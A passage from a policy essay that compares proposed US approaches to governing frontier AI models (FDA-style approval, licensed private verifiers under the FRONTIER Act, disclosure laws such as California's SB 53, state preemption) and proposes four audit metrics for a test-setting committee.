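Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service), takes up the idea. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, set federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also let the Commerce Department's centre limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. Jacobs calls the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill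 would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy in 2024 and found several weak points. A drug is one defined substance, while the AI product that an agency would approve is hard to define. Nobody can assign reliable odds to some of the possible harms. Many companies may be involved between a model's training and its use. The first two objections also apply to the illustration, which has to define a modified model and can test only for dangers that the committee has thought of.

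If the FDA cannot decide on a drug, though, the drug stays off the market, whereas the model in the illustration goes on sale if the agency cannot decide. An approval system like the FDA's therefore lets fewer dangerous models through, but it also delays harmless ones and gives officials who want to punish a company an easy way to do it. Congress could limit the delay by requiring approval only for models that reach the trigger score, but it would still need an annex to set that score and a quick way to revise it.

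### Private governance and licensed verifiers

Ball expects government regulators to adapt too slowly. He proposes that the government license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards, and let developers choose whether to join one. A developer that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of a model. Ball compares AI with the telephone network, arguing that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. The bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods of checking, so a bad rule in one would not bind the whole industry.

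Competition could also lower standards, because developers would have a reason to join the most lenient body. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Even so, when food companies picked their own judges, their panels drew on the same few people again and again. The reward for joining would also deprive victims of a cyberattack of a possible source of compensation, and a developer that did not fear lawsuits could stay out.

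Recent bills keep the private judges but require the largest companies to use them. A June 2026 draft would have the Commerce Department's centre license "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would have to hire one to check that they complied with the law. Roll Call reports that the same draft would have ended the centre's powers after three years, which would be a problem for the verifiers it had licensed. States are setting up voluntary versions for everyday risks such as unreliable business software, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

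The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee on the 23rd. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies meet these thresholds. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the developer's safeguards. It could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the government.

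Supporters and critics of verification both start from the lack of good tests. The Washington Examiner article argues for licensing private verifiers, rather than just funding the government to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet". Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, praises the bill for not fixing detailed technical standards in law. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, objects that audits and risk evaluations depend on methods nobody has developed. It argues that the framework presents its duties as a list, although they have to be done in order and the first steps are missing.

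The critics have the stronger argument when verifiers have no common standard. Each verifier could weigh benefits against risks differently, and the public could not tell a safer developer from one with a more lenient verifier. Verifiers would still be useful in the illustrated system, where they could run the secret tests and try to defeat the safeguards, all following the same method set out in the annex.

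The testers also have to be paid. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would bar developers from paying for a favorable result, but evaluators would still have a reason to please them, to win next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on verifiers' independence, which would help to reveal a problem but not prevent one. In the illustration, the agency assigns the testers and charges the developers.

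### Rules limited to disclosure

The fourth approach sets no technical rules. California chose it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), that bill would have required safeguards and outside audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a Board of Frontier Models. Its successor, SB 53, requires developers to publish their own safety rules. Anthropic argued for this approach in July 2025 on the grounds that evaluation methods go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would do harm.

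The argument is strong against putting a trigger score in a statute, but weaker against putting one in an annex that a committee can revise in 120 days. Disclosure laws also go out of date, as the 10^26 threshold shows, and they let a developer choose tests that its model will pass.

In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argues that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The letter gives little detail on how the government should keep its standards current.

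Anthropic has since moved somewhat beyond disclosure alone by including outside evaluations in its draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) still finds the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

The bills also differ on whether a federal rule should replace state ones. The June draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act barred new state duties on the subjects it covered. By December, Hashim and colleagues report, none of the three leading bills, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore adopt a tougher test than the annex's while the federal committee was still deciding,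 and developers would have to run both.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

An outside auditor could track four numbers each year. The warning levels are matters of judgement.

| Number | How to count it | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Median days to a binding change | From the filing of a proposal to its official date, with pending proposals counted at their current age | Above 180 |
| Share of tests that no longer tell models apart | Tests on which the five leading models' scores differ by less than the margin of error | Above one third |
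| Share of emergency orders never confirmed | Orders that lapse without a permanent rule | Above one half |
| Share of votes cast by members with ties to developers | Votes by members who, in the past three years, took a developer's pay, grants or free computing | Above one quarter |

The median has to include pending proposals, or the committee could improve it by finishing easy changes and ignoring hard ones. Suppose three proposals took 110, 120 and 130 days, and four others have been waiting for 200, 250, 300 and 400 days. The median of the three finished proposals is 120 days, as planned, but the median of all seven is already 200.

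When every leading model gets the same result on the simulated break-in, the auditor should report whether they all failed or all succeeded, and treat only universal success as a warning. If they all fail, the test is still useful because it shows that none of them can break in. If they all succeed, the duty to have outsiders attack the safeguards still applies, but the committee can no longer use the test to tell which model is the most dangerous.

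A high share of unconfirmed orders may mean that the agency raises false alarms or that the committee is too slow to confirm good orders. The median number of days would help show which. A share of zero across many orders is also suspicious, since the committee may be approving whatever the agency has done.

The example rules exclude developers' current employees and shareholders from the committee, but not former employees or researchers who depend on a developer's grants. If nine members each vote on 12 changes in a year and three of them have such ties, those three cast 36 of the 108 votes, or a third. The auditor should also calculate this share separately for changes that make a test easier. If the three members cast the deciding votes on most of those changes, the committee would have a problem even if the yearly share looked normal.
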